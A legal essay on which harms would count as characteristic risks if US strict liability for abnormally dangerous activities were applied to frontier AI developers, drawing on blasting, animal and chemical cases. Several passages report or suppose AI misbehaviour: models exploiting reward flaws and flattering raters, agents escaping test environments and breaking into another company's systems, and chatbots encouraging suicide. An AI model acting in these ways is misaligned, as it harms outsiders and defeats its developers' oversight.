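# Which harms count as characteristic risks of training capable AI models

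## The legal background and six example harms

Strict liability is a rule of accident law that makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, even if nobody proves carelessness. American courts reserve the rule for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities. Blasting is the standard example, and a blaster pays without proof of fault only for the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. Some legal scholars, including Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson, want to extend strict liability to the companies that build the most capable AI models; Ramakrishnan argues against it in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If strict liability were extended to these companies, the same limit would apply. Someone would then have to decide which of the many harms that can follow from training a capable model are characteristic, meaning the kind that justify strict liability, and which are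 accidents, crimes or software faults that happen to involve an AI company.

### Tort law and its forms of liability

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and recover money for it. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case, so a claim that succeeds in Maine can fail in New Hampshire. Legislatures can change any part of it by statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. People owe this duty to anyone their activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. Duties about emotional harm and reputation are narrower. AI developers already owe the general duty, even without a statute on AI.

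Negligence is a breach of that duty. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to act as a reasonably careful person would, and that this caused the injury. Causation can be harder to prove. Suppose a company skips a round of safety tests and its model later gives someone physically harmful advice. The plaintiff must show that the tests would have made a difference, for instance by leading the company to hold the model back. Courts sometimes relax that burden when the carelessness is plain. To judge whether a defendant was careful enough, they look at precedent, expert opinion and industry practice, and a defendant who has broken a safety statute aimed at the same sort of harm usually has a weak defense. On Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

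Products liability is a set of rules for businesses that sell or distribute defective goods, and it covers the whole chain of distribution, from manufacturer to shop. Lawyers often call it strict, though several of its tests weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, much as negligence does. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. A California court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot was. The rules also require a sale or some other commercial distribution. A company that runs a model only for its own purposes, or fails to stop a thief from copying it, has not distributed it commercially, so Ramakrishnan concludes that an injured person would have to rely on other parts of tort law.

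Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove "action, causation, and harm", as CALI's textbook chapter *Introduction to Strict Liability* summarises it, but need not prove fault. A Maine case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* shows the difference. Starting in October 2004, Maine Drilling & Blasting set off more than 100 blasts for a bridge project, the nearest about 100 feet from the home of Vera Dyer and her family. The middle of the basement floor sank by as much as three inches, and cracks spread from the base of the chimney. Six blasts had slightly exceeded the federal guideline for vibration, but the family's own expert said that blasting within the guideline could also damage a house on loose fill. Maine's old rule required the Dyers to prove negligence. In 2009 the state's highest court abandoned that rule, reasoning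 that those who benefit from blasting should bear its costs, rather than an unlucky neighbour.

The Dyers still had to prove that the blasts had damaged the house, and the trial court still had to decide whether this blasting was abnormally dangerous. A defendant can also raise defences to strict liability, such as the plaintiff's own carelessness. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* contrasts strict liability with the absolute liability that a home insurer takes on by contract, where the insurer pays for a fire even if the householder forgot to turn off the stove.

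An official comment on the rule, quoted in the same casebook, explains the choice of blasting by three features. The blaster chooses the activity for its own benefit and almost certainly knows the danger. Harm is likely even with every reasonable precaution. And the blast causes the damage with no meaningful contribution from the victim or anyone else. This last feature fits AI less well, because a model often causes harm through what someone else does with it.

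### The rules in the Restatements

Maine took its new rule from a Restatement. Restatements are published by the American Law Institute, a private membership organisation of legal scholars and practitioners, and each sets out a field of judge-made law as numbered rules with comments and illustrations. The institute writes them mainly for courts, in the voice of a judge announcing the law rather than in the mandatory terms of a statute (American Law Institute, 2025). According to The ALI Adviser, drafters may propose a better rule than the one most courts follow, provided they explain why it is better.

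Two short sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, issued in 1977 and reproduced in Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity*, deal with abnormally dangerous activities. Section 519(1) makes anyone who carries on such an activity liable for resulting harm to another's person, land or chattels (movable goods), even if they took "the utmost care" to prevent it. Section 519(2) limits the liability to "the kind of harm, the possibility of which makes the activity abnormally dangerous". The whole sorting of AI harms depends on this harm-within-the-risk limit. A blaster who cracks a neighbour's foundations is strictly liable for that damage. If the neighbour instead trips over a coil of the blaster's cable, the neighbour would have to prove negligence, because the risk of tripping over cables is not what makes blasting abnormally dangerous. Courts also face harder cases,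 since the words "kind of harm" do not settle how broadly to describe an accident.

Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous at all:

- (a) whether it carries a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their goods;
- (b) how likely it is that the harm will be great;
- (c) whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
- (d) how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
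- (e) whether it is out of place where the defendant carries it on;
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

In principle, a court weighs all six factors, and no single one is required. But in a 1999 review of roughly 100 decisions, Boston found that factor (c) almost always decides the case in practice, because judges think reasonable care can reduce nearly any risk to an acceptable level, and that plaintiffs rarely succeed. Whether training AI models would qualify remains in dispute, and Boston's findings are a reason not to assume that it would.

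An earlier version of the limit in section 519(2) appears in the first Restatement, from 1938, which used the term "ultrahazardous" and covered only harm resulting "from that which makes the activity ultrahazardous". Both texts draw on *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s. Mill owners had built a reservoir without knowing that old coal workings lay beneath it, and the water broke through and flooded a neighbour's mine. Justice Blackburn held that a person who brings onto land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in or answer for the natural consequences of its escape. The House of Lords affirmed the result but narrowed the principle to "non-natural" uses of land, which later English judges took to mean unusual ones. Even in this early form, liability was limited to harm caused by the water's escape and did not cover everything that might go wrong at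 a mill.

In the *Restatement (Third)*, whose volume on physical harm dates from 2010, the Institute replaced the six factors with two conditions, which Lewis & Clark Law School's handout *Strict Liability* reproduces as section 20. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when all actors, not just the defendant, use reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". The new conditions omit the community's interest in the activity and the suitability of the place. Common usage, formerly one of the six factors, now rules an activity out on its own.

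Section 20 also covers only physical harm, which in the Third Restatement means bodily harm, including illness and death, and damage to land or tangible goods. Someone who has lost only money cannot recover under it. A neighbouring rule on animals gives a simple example of the harm-within-the-risk limit. The owner of an animal with a known, abnormal dangerous tendency is strictly liable only "if the harm ensues from that dangerous tendency".

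A Restatement does not bind a court until the court adopts it. Balganesh (2022), in *Relying on Restatements*, observes that courts in every American jurisdiction routinely cite the Restatements and law students learn to regard them as "highly persuasive". The Texas legislature has declared by statute that Restatements are "not controlling" in the state's courts, and *What is Persuasive Authority and When Does it Stop Being Persuasive* (2020) examines how much weight they still carry there.

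States differ in how they assign liability for blasting. By the Maine court's count in 2009, at least 41 states had some form of strict liability for it, but most jurisdictions had adopted neither the First nor the Second Restatement and simply held the blaster liable once the plaintiff proved causation. New Hampshire still required negligence. Massachusetts applied strict liability to damage from flying debris and negligence to damage from vibration, so a single explosion could fall under both standards. A court that wanted to apply strict liability to only some harms from AI could cite Massachusetts as precedent for dividing a single activity this way.

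The Institute also has a project specifically on AI, which began in 2024 and is described in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute's advisers met to discuss a draft on 26 June 2026. The project will produce a set of Principles, which the Institute addresses mainly to legislatures, agencies and private bodies.

### How a company builds and releases a model

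An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule, but a modern model's behaviour comes from its weights, a vast collection of numbers that a training process sets and that people cannot read the way they read code. Frontier models are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, and laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train them. Ramakrishnan gives a lawyer's account of how companies make frontier models.

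The first stage is pre-training. The model's weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm gives the model part of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this many times on an enormous body of text taken largely from the internet. The resulting model can continue a passage plausibly but do little else.

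Further training makes the model useful. In fine-tuning, the company trains the model on selected examples of good answers, or on material from a specialized field such as law. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The score may be based on human preferences or on checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, where this method has produced very large gains. Developers use the same techniques to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a model may also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring or to flatter the people who rate it. The company can also connect the model to other software so that it can search the web, run programs or operate a computer. A model that makes and carries out plans in this way is called an agent.

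Throughout development, staff and outside evaluators test what a model can do, including whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and how often it behaves badly without anyone wanting it to. These tests carry risks of their own. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm to measure its abilities, and the worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Tests also miss some abilities. A little extra fine-tuning or better supporting software can sharply raise a model's performance, so its most dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release.

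Internal use means running the model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company later releases it. Companies do this mainly to speed up AI research, but also to test and monitor other models. Even without customer access, a model in this phase can reach the outside world if it escapes, if someone steals it, or if the company gives it work to do online.

A company can release a model in several ways. In a closed release, people use the model through a website or a programming interface while the company keeps the weights, watches for abuse and can cut off access. In an open release, the company publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the model and, with modest skill, remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. Other arrangements fall between these two and give some users earlier or fuller access than others. Anthropic, for example, let custodians of critical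 infrastructure use a powerful model before releasing it more broadly. A rule about "training" could cover only pre-training and fine-tuning or extend through release, and the choice affects which harms the rule can address.

### Six example harms

A judge, legislator or insurer who applied section 519(2) to a frontier developer would have to place harms as unlike one another as these:

- (a) AI agents under test at their developer get out of the test environment and enter another company's computers.
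- (b) A model helps a novice make progress towards a biological weapon.
- (c) A chatbot encourages a user's suicide, and the user dies.
- (d) A model gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies for want of the right treatment.
- (e) A swindler uses a model to write and send fraudulent e-mail in bulk.
- (f) A lorry delivering servers for a training run hits a pedestrian.

The break-in resembles a real event from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bereaved families have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies over suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five suits over harm to teenagers. There is no public record of a biological attack that a model made possible. But OpenAI said in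 February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them had reached that point. The misdiagnosis and the bulk e-mail come from Ramakrishnan's hypotheticals, although in the original e-mail example the sender is spreading malware.

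## How courts decide whether a harm falls within the risk

To classify one of these harms, a court would first describe the risk that justifies strict liability, then describe the harm that happened, and then decide whether the harm is an instance of that risk. The first step causes most of the difficulty, because an activity carries many risks and a judge can describe each of them broadly or narrowly.

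The Second Restatement uses explosives to show which harms fall within the risk, in a comment that the Court of Appeals of Washington quoted at length in *Washington State University v. Industrial Rock Products, Inc.* (1984). Storing dynamite in a city is abnormally dangerous because an explosion would hurt people nearby. If the dynamite explodes, its owner is liable without proof of fault. If part of the storehouse wall falls on a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian must prove that someone built or maintained the wall carelessly. The comment treats a truck carrying explosives the same way. An explosion on the road leads to strict liability, but a pedestrian whom the truck runs over must prove negligent driving.

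Example (f), the lorry that hits a pedestrian while delivering servers for a training run, has the same result. Even if a court had already held that training capable models is abnormally dangerous, the pedestrian could not use strict liability, because no model was running on the servers at the time and a lorry full of refrigerators would have done the same damage. The pedestrian could still sue for negligence.

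Swapping the cargo, or the animal, is a useful check in other cases too. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) quotes another of the drafters' examples, about a tame bear. If the bear mauls someone, its keeper is liable without proof of fault. If the bear escapes, falls asleep on a dark road and a careful driver runs into it, the driver has to prove that the keeper was negligent. A sleeping cow would have caused the same crash. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of gasoline broke loose for reasons nobody could explain, burst into flames and killed a motorist. The cargo did matter there, because a trailer full of milk might have caused a collision but would not have exploded. Washington's supreme court held the haulier strictly liable.

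### Mink, stolen dynamite and a chemical spill

The Washington Supreme Court's *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954) concerned mother mink that killed their kittens when blasting frightened them. In May 1951, a timber company began blasting a road about two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch. Mink give birth in May, and the mothers are very excitable while the kittens are small. They were used to the trains and heavy traffic near the ranch, but the company's two daily blasts rattled the boxes on their cages, and many of the mothers ran back and forth and killed their kittens. After 35 or 40 kittens had died, the ranch manager told the company, which cut its usual charge from 19 or 20 sticks of explosive to 14 and kept blasting. Foster sued for the kittens killed after that conversation, and the trial judge awarded him $1,953.68 without finding negligence.

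The supreme court reversed the award. Drawing on earlier decisions and common experience, it held that blasting is "ultrahazardous", the older word for abnormally dangerous, because debris may strike people or property, or ground tremors and air shock waves may damage them directly. A frightened mink killing her young did not fit that description. The court concluded that Foster would lose even if the risk included frightening domestic animals into causing damage. The vibration at that distance was no worse than what occurs in ordinary life, and the court attributed the loss to "the exceedingly nervous disposition of mink".

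When the losses in the lawsuit occurred, the company already knew that its blasting was killing mink kittens. The limit therefore excludes some harms that the defendant foresaw. Foster might have succeeded under another legal theory. The judges mentioned trespass and a state law that required notice before blasting within 1,500 feet of a fur farm at certain times of year. A Utah court had rejected a nearly identical claim because the mother mink broke the chain of causation, but the Washington judges accepted that blasting had caused the deaths and treated the limit as a matter of policy.

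A developer sued over example (c), the chatbot user's suicide, might borrow the argument about nervous mink and point to the user's fragile state of mind. The argument would be weaker in that case because any chatbot with millions of users will have many in distress, whereas few blasters work near a mink ranch.

In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held companies strictly liable for an explosion that thieves had caused. The companies leased and ran a storage magazine outside Anchorage, where about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in December 1973, damaging buildings up to two miles away and in some cases farther. Thieves had set off the explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft, and the companies argued that this relieved them of liability. The court reasoned that storing explosives threatened a particular kind of result, an explosion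 at the storage site, and that this result had occurred. Requiring the companies to have foreseen "the precise details of the intervening cause" would, in the court's view, defeat the purpose of strict liability.

The Washington case that quotes the dynamite comment also began with a suspected theft, but the court rejected strict liability. A blaster's helper at a quarry apparently took explosives from his employer and set them off in a university dormitory some 300 miles away. The university sought about $200,000 for the damage. The Court of Appeals of Washington described the risk of storing and using explosives as harm to people and property "within the range of the explosives' destructive force". Read literally, those words cover the dormitory, but the judges excluded it because nothing had exploded at the quarry or in its magazine. Their description of the risk therefore included a place,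 as the Alaskan description did.

The location of the damage is a poor guide to whether a harm from AI falls within the risk. A blast does its damage near the explosives, so a judge can limit the risk to a rough area around the site. The agents in example (a) did their damage on another company's computers, which could have been on another continent, and a copied model can run wherever someone has the hardware. A court that followed the explosives cases would need a different limit. It might use the developer's control over the model, so that harm from a model on the developer's own machines would fall within the risk wherever the damage occurred.

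Some harms follow directly from the dangerous event and still fall outside strict liability. The United States District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania considered such a harm in *Herman v. Welland Chemical, Ltd* (1984). According to the complaint, a truck carrying 18 tons of aluminium chloride hit a highway barrier in the rain, and the chemical reacted with the water to form a cloud of hydrochloric gas. Officials closed ten miles of road. About six hours later and a few miles away, a driver ran over the warning flares and struck two volunteer firemen who were directing traffic. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that shipping the chemical was abnormally dangerous, but dismissed the strict liability claim because a car hitting a fireman is not what makes such shipments dangerous.

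The firemen's negligence claim went ahead because a jury might find that careless transport of chemicals could foreseeably close a highway and cause traffic accidents. In this respect, strict liability covers less than negligence does. By the same reasoning, an engineer who crashes a car while hurrying to shut down a runaway agent would have to prove that the developer was careless to recover damages.

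### How broadly to describe the risk

Section 29 of the Third Restatement limits liability for torts in general to physical harms that "result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The drafters dropped the traditional phrase "proximate cause", and Steenson (2023) describes their key question as whether the harm was "of the same general type" as the harms that made the conduct tortious.

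The Supreme Court of Iowa's *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) quotes an illustration in which a hunter comes home and hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter is not liable for the toe, because handing over the gun was careless only in that the child might shoot someone. But a lawyer for the child could describe the risk as "a child might get hurt while handling a gun", which would include the broken toe. How broadly or narrowly someone describes a risk when comparing a harm with it is called the level of generality.

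The outcome of the Iowa case depended on that choice. James Kaczinski and Michelle Lockwood took a trampoline apart and left the pieces loose in their yard, about 38 feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later, a thunderstorm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved, rolled his car and was injured. The trial court asked whether the couple could have foreseen that the trampoline would end up on the road, decided they could not, and threw out the case. The Supreme Court of Iowa asked whether serious injury to a motorist was among the harms they risked by leaving the parts untied near a road. A jury could reasonably find that it was, so the court sent the case back for trial.

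Critics have long complained that such a flexible test decides nothing. *Foreseeability Conventions* reports their argument that almost any event is foreseeable when described abstractly and unforeseeable when described in detail, so judges can reach whichever result they like.

Courts partly answer this question by separating the type of harm from its manner and extent. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information site, explains the distinction for negligence. The type of harm must be foreseeable, but the defendant doesn't have to foresee how it will happen or how bad it will be. Someone who spills oil at a dock must pay for the mess, but not for a fire that a welder's sparks start in the oil, if nobody could have foreseen a fire. If a lamp might foreseeably burn a child, the defendant must pay even if the lamp burns the child by exploding, which nobody expected.

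Courts can draw the line between the type and the manner of harm in different places. In *Doughty v. Turner*, an English case of 1963, a cover made of a material called sindanyo reacted chemically with very hot liquid in a vat, and the eruption burned the workers nearby. *Foreseeability Decoded* (2015) points out that burns from a splash were a foreseeable type of harm, but scientists did not yet know that sindanyo could react in this way. The defendant was not liable. A court could have reached the opposite result by treating the reaction as an unexpected manner of being burned, like the exploding lamp.

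*Doughty* matters for AI because developers often learn of a failure only when it happens. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that when a system fails, its developers "didn't know it would fail in this particular way", yet the failure can reveal what they knew or should have known about its risks. He was discussing how juries should set damages, but the point also applies to how broadly courts should describe a harm. Harm from AI may be foreseeable in type but surprising in nearly every detail. A court that followed *Doughty* could excuse a developer whenever the mechanism was new to science, as it often would be with new models. The Alaskan judges' approach fits AI better because they refused to demand precise details, and they were deciding a strict liability case.

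That still leaves many possible descriptions of the type. Here are four for the break-in in example (a), from broad to narrow:

| Description of the risk | What falls inside it |
|---|---|
| Software does something its maker did not intend | The break-in, the wrong diagnosis in example (d), and a payroll error at any business |
| A capable model does things that its developer cannot predict or control | The break-in, and perhaps the wrong diagnosis |
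| An agent under test gets out and enters other people's computers | The break-in, but not the same conduct by an agent after release |
| An agent under test gets out through one particular flaw in one particular program | This break-in and almost nothing else |

The broadest description of the risk would make AI companies strictly liable for faults that every software company has, while the narrowest would limit strict liability to repeats of the last accident. A sensible court would choose a description between these two, and the example of the wrong diagnosis shows how much liability depends on which one it chooses.

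Judges would probably make that choice. Juries usually compare the harm with the risk in negligence cases, but judges did so themselves in the mink, dormitory and firemen cases. Judges also decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, as Weil and the Supreme Court of Alaska note. The first judge to hold that training AI models is abnormally dangerous would have to give reasons, and those reasons would do much to define the risk in later cases.

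### How the reasons for strict liability shape the risk

Section 29's drafters recommended its test as a way of "confining liability's scope to the reasons for holding the actor liable". Those reasons are old and fairly settled for blasting but still open for AI, where the harms covered would depend on which reasons are accepted. Simons finds six reasons for strict liability in the comments to the Third Restatement and considers five of them plausible. He finds the sixth, that the defendant was the only real cause of the harm, highly problematic.

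One reason for strict liability is that negligence can be hard to prove. An explosion may destroy the evidence that the blaster used too large a charge, and under strict liability the victim doesn't need that evidence. The Restatement's drafters thought this a weak argument, and Simons agrees. Courts can already let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*. But a court might give the argument more weight for AI, where even the developer cannot interpret a model's weights. The risk would then be harm that nobody can trace to a careless decision, and the wrong diagnosis could well fall within it.

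Another reason is that strict liability affects how much of an activity people carry on. Courts are poor at judging whether a company should have blasted at all, or in that neighbourhood, so negligence suits tend to focus on how carefully it blasted. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even when it was careful, so it has to consider whether each blast is worth it. Applied to AI, this would direct attention to the harm that remains after careful training and testing, such as harm from agents that escape a well-built test environment.

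A third reason is fairness, which Simons calls nonreciprocal risk. A tiger's owner endangers neighbours who keep no tigers, whereas drivers endanger one another to roughly the same degree. A court that considered this would describe the risk of AI as a danger to outsiders, such as a firm that trains no models and finds someone else's agents in its computers.

Simons adds that those who benefit from blasting should bear its costs, the argument that persuaded Maine's highest court in the Dyers' case. Section 24(a) of the Third Restatement applies this idea by barring strict liability claims from anyone who approached the dangerous activity "for the purpose of securing some benefit". A zoo is strictly liable if an escaped tiger injures a local resident, but a visitor injured by the tiger must prove negligence. A vet injured while treating a dangerous dog must also prove negligence, as must a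 landowner harmed by blasting they asked for on their own land.

This exception could matter more for AI than any description of the risk. The user in example (c) sought a benefit from the chatbot, either company or help, and the patient in example (d) may have sought one by asking the model for a diagnosis. A court would first have to decide whether using a finished model counts as contact with the activity of training it. If it does, the families of the user and the patient would have to sue for negligence or products liability, even if suicides and wrong diagnoses were the kind of harm that makes AI dangerous. The company in example (a) sought nothing from the agents that broke in, so section 24(a) would not affect its claim.

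But "benefit" can be defined as broadly or narrowly as "risk". Simons points out that blasting makes buildings cheaper, so in a sense everyone benefits from it, and a definition that broad no longer distinguishes blasters from their neighbours. AI companies could similarly argue that everyone benefits from cheaper software or faster medical research.

### Why have a limit

The Washington Supreme Court took its justification from William Prosser, later the chief drafter of the Second Restatement's rules on the subject. Prosser accepted that "a dangerous enterprise must pay its way within reasonable limits", but not that it should be liable for every harm it might cause, however extreme. Section 29's drafters added that people find it fair and proportionate for defendants to pay only for the risks they wrongly created.

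Equal treatment is another argument for limiting strict liability to characteristic risks. A supermarket whose lorry hits a pedestrian pays only if someone proves negligence. If an AI company had to pay for the same kind of collision without proof of negligence, it would have a reason to hire outside hauliers but no additional reason to train its models more safely.

The argument for dropping the limit also starts from incentives. Weil told Filan that the price of an AI product does not reflect harm to third parties, and that developers will take the right amount of care only if they have to pay for that harm. On this argument, it doesn't matter whether the harm is typical of AI. But traffic accidents also harm third parties, and nobody has shown why AI companies alone should pay for them without proof of fault.

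No court can collect damages for human extinction, and Weil puts the ceiling on current insurance policies at around $10 billion. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, to smaller cases that could have gone much worse. A jury would estimate how much uninsurable risk the developer had created and consider how far precautions against the harm in the lawsuit would have reduced that risk. The ordinary test decides only whether a harm falls within strict liability, while damages under Weil's proposal would vary with how closely the harm was related to a catastrophe.

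### Three other formulations

The *Principles of European Tort Law*, which a group of scholars published in 2005 as a model for courts and legislatures, come closest to the American rule. Article 5:101 makes a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity strictly liable for damage "characteristic to the risk presented by the activity", and it defines such activities almost exactly as the Third Restatement does. But the Principles count immaterial harm to a legally protected interest as damage, while the Third Restatement's rule covers only physical harm. If the agents in example (a) copied private files and broke nothing, an American court using the Third Restatement could reject strict liability because there was no physical harm, while a court using the Principles could go on to consider whether data theft is characteristic of the risk AI presents.

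"Characteristic" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a harm happens often or that it arises from what is special about the activity. A biological attack carried out with a model's help, as in example (b), has no public precedent, so it would not be characteristic in the first sense. The second sense fits the article better, because the article lets a court treat a risk as significant for its seriousness as well as its likelihood.

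Judge Henry Friendly used the word "characteristic" for a wider purpose in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A sailor came back drunk from shore leave to a Coast Guard ship that was under repair in a floating dry dock. He turned some wheels on the dock wall, which opened valves and flooded the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks, and the dock partly sank. Friendly held the government liable because an employer cannot justly disown "accidents which may fairly be said to be characteristic of its activities". Sailors crossing a dock will do some damage, even though nobody could have predicted that this sailor would turn those wheels. The government would not have been liable if he had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

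*Bushey* concerns an employer's liability for its employees, so it requires wrongdoing by an employee, but it covers ordinary business risks that both the Restatement and the European Principles leave out. If the driver in example (f) works for the AI company and drives carelessly on a delivery, the company is liable, since road accidents are characteristic of any business that runs lorries. As Simons notes, the legal scholar Gregory Keating defends a broader strict liability for the characteristic risks of an enterprise, on the principle that those who profit from imposing a risk should bear the cost of the resulting accidents. A court that extended this idea to AI without requiring an employee's wrongdoing could also hold the company liable for the wrong diagnosis, since occasional mistakes are a normal part of selling medical advice, whether or not they make the business abnormally dangerous.

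The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Niki Luftfahrt* (2019), case C-532/18. On a flight from Mallorca to Vienna, a cup of hot coffee tipped over and scalded a six-year-old girl. Nobody could establish whether a faulty folding table or the vibration of the aircraft had tipped it. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, makes airlines liable when an "accident" on board injures a passenger, and the airline's side argued that the word covers only hazards typical of aviation. The court disagreed. It held that an accident, in the ordinary sense of the word, is an unforeseen, harmful and involuntary event, and that the passenger does not have to show that it was connected with flying.

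Under the Third Restatement, the girl would have lost for two reasons, because coffee also spills in cafés and because passengers benefit from the flight. The Restatement leaves airline passengers to negligence law for the second reason, even in places where people on the ground can use strict liability after a crash. The treaty does the reverse and protects passengers.

*Niki Luftfahrt* also gives a practical reason for dropping the limit. If the girl had needed to link the spill to a hazard of flying, she might have lost merely because nobody knew why the cup fell. Victims of AI could face the same difficulty if nobody can explain a model's behavior. But the court could be generous because the treaty limits liability in other ways. It covers only injuries to passengers on board or while boarding or leaving, and the airline can reduce its payment by proving that the passenger was careless.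 Above a fixed sum, originally 100,000 special drawing rights (a unit of account of the International Monetary Fund), the airline can avoid further payment by proving that it was not at fault.

An AI statute that followed this pattern might cover every accidental injury at a data centre during a training run. A visitor who tripped over a cable would recover without proving fault, which none of the other three formulations would allow on its own. The company whose computers the agents entered from the data centre would recover nothing unless the legislature also wrote a rule for harm outside the building.

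## Naming the activity and deciding whether it qualifies

A harm can only be characteristic of a particular activity, so a court has to name the activity before it can sort the six examples. That choice also affects who pays, because strict liability falls on whoever carries on the activity. Advocates of strict liability for AI have named different activities. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes "training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties", which would place liability on the developer. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, considers doctors' use of a risk-prediction tool, which would place it on the hospital. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, suggests that testing or using a model could make the company that hosts it and the person using it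 jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either.

### Five candidate activities

The table shows which examples would remain under five possible choices. Example (f), the lorry, is in none of the rows because it falls outside the limit whatever a court calls the activity.

| Activity | Examples that remain |
|---|---|
| All AI development | (a) break-in, (b) weapon, (c) suicide, (d) wrong diagnosis, (e) fraudulent e-mail |
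| Training above a set amount of computation | (a), if the agents' model crossed the line; (b) to (e) only if the law also counts release as part of training |
| Training and deploying systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties | (a) and (c); (b) and (d) are arguable |
| Internal use | (a) |
| Release | (b), (c), (d) and (e) |

The broadest definition of the activity covers the most examples but is the hardest to defend. Zachary Henderson (2026) points out in *Rethinking Robot Liability* that a treadmill with AI in it does not pose the same risk as a demolition robot. An activity that includes both has no particular danger common to all of it, so no harm can be characteristic of it. Henderson also argues that no current theory of tort law could justify a separate system of strict liability for AI harms alone. His target is strict liability for every AI harm, which neither Weil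 nor Henson wants. He favors tailored legislation where an AI activity could cause a catastrophe. A court that applied the test used for blasting to one kind of model would be working within the existing system of strict liability.

A computation threshold is easier to apply, because a developer can count the operations in a training run before anyone gets hurt. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that pairs a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a test of the AI system's capabilities. Some such test is necessary because a large amount of computation is not harmful in itself. The threshold determines who can be a defendant, but not which of their harms count. It can also treat similar harms differently. The wrong diagnosis in example (d) could still count if it came from a frontier model, but would be excluded if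 it came from a small model trained only on medical records.

Weil's magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* comes closer to naming a danger when it describes systems with "poorly understood capabilities and goals". The break-in and the suicide still qualify under "goals", because the developer wanted neither. The weapon might qualify under "capabilities" if the developer learned only after release that its model could help a novice build one. The fraudulent e-mail does not qualify, because any developer expects a model to write e-mail on request. The diagnosis is harder to classify, because everybody knows that models make mistakes but nobody can predict which patient will be misdiagnosed. Judges would also find the description hard to use, because predictability is a matter of degree and each side would bring experts to argue about how well the developer understood its model.

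Some of the examples arise from internal use and others from release. The agents in (a) broke in while their developer was still testing them, and the next four harms can occur only if a customer or other outsider has access. The division is not strict, because someone who stole a copy of an unreleased model could use it for (b) or (e). The Washington decision on stolen explosives suggests that strict liability for internal use would not cover harms caused with a stolen model, because the damage happened elsewhere and someone else caused it.

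### Three arguments for strict liability

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) builds on the fact that negligence suits tend to examine how carefully people act rather than whether they should act at all. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way and ask only whether a developer followed well-established safety practices. A developer could do all the customary testing, know that its safeguards would probably fail, and still owe nothing when somebody got around them to run an enormous scam. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm that customary precautions don't prevent.

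Weil has also applied the Third Restatement's two conditions. He thinks that training a frontier model is clearly not a matter of common usage, "at least with current technology", because it takes so much computation. The controversial condition is the other one, a highly significant risk that remains despite reasonable care. In his view the evidence supports it, since care may not reduce the risk of catastrophic misalignment or misuse far enough. (Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developer and user did not want.)

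Henson applies the Second Restatement's six factors to a tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had historically spent less on health care, partly because they had less access to it, so the tool tended to pass them over even when they were sicker than white patients. A 2019 study of 49,618 patients exposed the problem, and the manufacturer found the same pattern in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. The tool's creators had not noticed the problem, and Henson argues that doctors using the tool with ordinary care could not have noticed it either, because they saw neither the training data nor the overall results.

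This argument applies only indirectly to frontier developers, because the dangerous activity is the use of a single-purpose predictive algorithm in hospitals. Henson also limits the argument to injuries to people, land and personal property, and does not claim that it covers all AI.

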